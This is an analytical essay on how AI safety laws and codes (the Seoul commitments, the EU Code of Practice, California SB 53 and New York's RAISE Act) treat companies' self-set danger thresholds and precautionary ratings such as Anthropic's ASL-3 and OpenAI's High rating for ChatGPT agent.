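Governments and companies agreed on the format a year before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary promises by 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records each company's promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and describe what the company will do if a model reaches one. By 7 February 2025 the UK government had added more companies to the list.

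Much of this reappears in the later laws.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" | The company | The company |
| What it must explain | How it chose them, with examples of intolerable risk | Why they keep the risk acceptable | How it approaches defining them |
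| If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | It does not develop or deploy the model | It does not proceed with the model | Whatever its own framework says |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

California requires less than the companies promised in Seoul. A framework under SB 53 must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before a release, but it does not have to prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

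The main elements of the EU Code also appeared early in its drafting. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, described a draft from when the drafters still hoped to finish by 2 May 2025. Under that draft, companies were already expected to sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. Anthropic made its ASL-3 decision three weeks after that target date.

Timing is a good explanation for why the EU Code and New York's text of June 2025 leave out the determinations, but a poor one for the two final American laws, which lawmakers finished after all four had been made. The Assembly amendments that gave SB 53 its final form date from 5 September 2025, according to a legislative analysis on GovBuddy. That was four weeks after the last determination, and by then the bill no longer included a duty to report when a model reaches a threshold. New York's governor and legislators agreed to rewrite the RAISE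 Act in December 2025, after two updates of the International AI Safety Report had described the determinations, but the new text does not mention them either.

### What a law can name

A statute may last for decades, but a leading model is out of date within months. OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent was remarkable in July 2025. Since then, the company has applied the rating much more widely, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes the first model in the Instant series to be treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A law that had singled out ChatGPT agent as unusually dangerous would soon have looked odd.

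This is a good reason to keep models out of the rules themselves, but a weaker reason to keep them out of everything around the rules, because all three texts name outside bodies or documents, or provide for officials to do so. The findings at the start of *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) name the governor's expert report, which discusses Claude Opus 4, and the legislature could have added a sentence there on what the companies had decided. The EU Code names a RAND report on protecting model weights as an example of guidance that a company can measure its security against. The text that the New York State Legislature passed in 2026 requires the state's new office to publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it.

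European officials could use a developer's determination without amending the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter, a company identifying its model's risks must consider relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends it or publishes. The AI Office could therefore circulate a notice that one developer could not rule out a biological danger, and every signatory with a similar model would have to consider it. The chairs and vice-chairs also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, to allow emergency updates in rare cases, and to issue guidance as the technology changes. Legal form explains why the rules omit the determinations, but not why legislative findings and official guidance omit them too.

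### Weak evidence and unlike levels

Legislators would have had difficulty using the determinations as evidence. None of the developers claimed to have proof of danger, so a bill that cited the determinations as proof would have been wrong. The three companies had also measured their models against different levels, so anyone who wanted to copy a threshold into law would have had to choose one company's version or write a new one.

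Governments had planned to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said they would work with companies and researchers to identify these thresholds and aimed to develop proposals before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

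The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is close to OpenAI's High level, which concerns meaningful help to a novice, although a non-state actor could also be a trained group. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all came later, and none of them makes this wording a test that officials can apply to a model. Governments had common wording before the companies' 2025 announcements, and the laws still left the level to the companies, so the differences between the companies' levels cannot be the whole explanation. Measurement was probably the harder problem, because "meaningfully" means little until somebody decides which test to use and what score counts.

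Lawmakers were not this strict about evidence in general. For evidence on biological weapons, the committee that examined SB 53 relied on a 2023 classroom exercise, which was weaker than Anthropic's trial. In the EU Code's opening principles, signatories recognise the importance of precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, a situation much like the companies' own in 2025. A law could have used the companies' precautionary determinations as good evidence that tests can fail to settle whether AI models are dangerous, even though they were poor evidence that the models are dangerous.

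### Private findings and public duties

Lawmakers may also have thought it improper for a company's opinion of its own product to decide what the law requires. SB 53 contains some evidence of this. When California's Department of Technology advises on updating the definitions of the models and developers covered, it must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training, or at least before release, that the law will apply to them. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability determination meets neither criterion well, since a developer makes it after at least some training, using tests that few outsiders can repeat. A developer can, however, plan its use of computing power in advance, and its revenue appears in its accounts.

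However, SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the safeguards in that framework depend on how the developer rates its model. A developer's private findings therefore do not affect whether the law covers it, but they do affect much of what it must do once covered. The text suggests that legislators wanted coverage to be predictable and were content to leave the rest to the companies. If they objected in principle to private findings having public effects, they did not apply that objection consistently.

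Industry pressure explains some changes better than any of these four reasons. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the cuts to the RAISE Act followed pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. The governor presented the result as a "unified benchmark" with California. New York mostly adopted the result of California's decision, so it is not an independent example of lawmakers weighing the determinations and deciding against them.

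### The same people, two kinds of document

Three people worked on both the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report, which cites the determinations by name. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Report and one of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired another of the groups and was a senior adviser to the Report. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, an AI policy organisation, was a vice-chair of Bengio's group and a writer of the Report. The Report's November 2025 update lists all three.

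Timing, as well as the type of document, may explain why the Code and the Report used the findings differently. The Code appeared in July 2025, when only Anthropic had made its determination, while the Report's updates came after all four determinations.

OpenAI raised its assessment of biological risk to "medium" for its model o1 in September 2024, early enough to avoid the problem of dates. Bengio's report of January 2025 named the company and the model. The drafters of the Code had another six months to use the same fact, but the final chapter does not mention it. Bengio knew about the rating and considered it worth citing in a scientific report, so neither ignorance nor timing can explain the omission in this case.

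The Code's chairs and vice-chairs published a statement on the same day as the chapter. The statement names three models, including Claude Opus 4, but the chapter names no AI model or developer. The same people were evidently willing to name models when writing in their own voice. They did not mention the ASL-3 decision even in the statement, because they were writing about staffing, funding and the scope of the rules and did not need it.

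These comparisons support the view that the type of document matters, but they do not show why. A rule has legal consequences that a scientific report lacks, but the two documents also had different purposes, and different people had a say in them. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in the consultation on the Code, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), whereas the Report's writers had full discretion over its content. The documents also share less authorship than it appears, since Schaake was one of 23 senior advisers to the Report and may have had little influence on the passages about the determinations.

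### ChatGPT agent with a lower rating

Although the laws leave out the companies' findings, a finding can change what a company has to do. Suppose that OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent below High in July 2025 on the same evidence, and that each law was in force and covered the model. The evidence would have allowed that rating. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had not rated o3 High.

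The rating activated the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at the High level, as the company confirmed in *ChatGPT agent*. According to the LessWrong post, it also led OpenAI to argue for the first time that a model was safe because its safeguards worked, rather than because the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

Under the EU Code, OpenAI would still have had to justify releasing the model if it had given it a lower rating, but with a different argument. If High was one of its risk tiers, the safeguards it had promised for that tier would no longer have been due automatically. It would still have had to give the AI Office all the relevant test results, with samples. Without the extra safeguards, it would have had to show that the model's capabilities alone left the risk acceptable, with a margin for anything the tests had missed. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI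 had been warning since February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. The Code also requires action when a risk will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, so a rating just below High would have helped OpenAI little.

The rating matters much more under SB 53. With the agent rated High, California could have sought a penalty if OpenAI had released it without the promised safeguards, assuming a court accepted that a precautionary rating counts. Those safeguards would have been optional if OpenAI had rated the agent below High. The company would still have had to publish a summary of its assessment and avoid misleading statements, but it could have defended the lower rating as reasonable and made in good faith.

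The result under the RAISE Act would have depended on the version. The June 2025 text required appropriate safeguards and barred any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however the developer rated its model. OpenAI could have used a lower rating only as part of its defence. Dropping the safeguards as well would have weakened its legal position by making the release riskier. The text that takes effect in January 2027 works like California's law.

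| Law | What a lower rating would have removed | What would have stayed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The automatic link to the safeguards promised for the High tier | Full report to the AI Office; proof that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| SB 53 | The enforceable duty to apply the High safeguards | Published summary of results; ban on misleading statements |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Nothing | Appropriate safeguards; ban on releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
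| RAISE Act, 2027 text | The same duty as in California | The same duties as in California |

The company's own finding would thus have mattered most under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which require the least checking of whether that finding is right. Companies also have the strongest incentive under these laws to rate their models' dangerous capabilities low.

### Who should set the threshold

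Critics of self-set thresholds point out that a company can rewrite its own promises. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including both capability thresholds and tests that would give early warning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. The company answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it could not change its commitments whenever it wanted. The chief executive and another senior officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to keep the company accountable.

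Some of this criticism is weaker now than in May 2025, when companies faced no legal penalty for breaking such a policy. California now requires companies to follow their frameworks and publish any changes to them, and the EU Code's rule about an unreached tier restores something like Anthropic's original promise. Both the California law and the Code still let a company raise a threshold if it can give reasons.

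Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article and commented on drafts of the Code, wants future regulation to go further and set explicit limits on acceptable risk. His model is American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. He also compares the companies' frameworks and finds gaps that a common rule could close. In mid-2025, for example, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's did not address loss of control. But he concedes that regulators would find it hard to set standard thresholds for every risk while the methods are so new.

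That concession is important because aviation regulators can compare their limit with a long record of flights and accidents, but no comparable record exists for biological attacks with AI.

A legislature could set a level of capability instead, as the ministers in Seoul intended, but tests become less useful as models improve. If a legislature had written Anthropic's cutoff on the Virology Capabilities Test into law early in 2025, it would have covered even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic kept under ordinary safeguards, and would soon have stopped distinguishing between leading models. Research comparing the companies' frameworks also suggests that legislators had no shared level to copy. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' policies cover many of the same activities, which legislators could easily copy, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report shows how differently the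 companies define their levels.

Defenders of company thresholds also value candour. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praises OpenAI for rating the agent High without definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed account of its tests and safeguards. A law covering only models proven dangerous would have required nothing of OpenAI. Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also asks how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, and says the real test will be how they perform in practice. Candour helps outsiders raise such questions, but it does not answer them. Companies may also become less candid once a cautious rating can lead to a penalty.

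The EU Code takes a middle course. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies may choose how much risk to accept, but that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a company can approve its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market, when it may already have most of the test results. Even so, a requirement for measurable tiers would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's defence depended on autonomy, for which it had set no threshold.

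Legislators could also let companies choose their own thresholds but set the standard of proof in law, by requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below its threshold. By the developers' own accounts, this rule would have covered Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, even though the two companies use different thresholds. It would also give companies a reason to test well, because a developer with small trials and wide margins of error would have to add safeguards that better evidence might have shown to be unnecessary. But the developer would still judge whether it had ruled out the danger, so the rule would work only if someone else with access to the tests could check that judgment.
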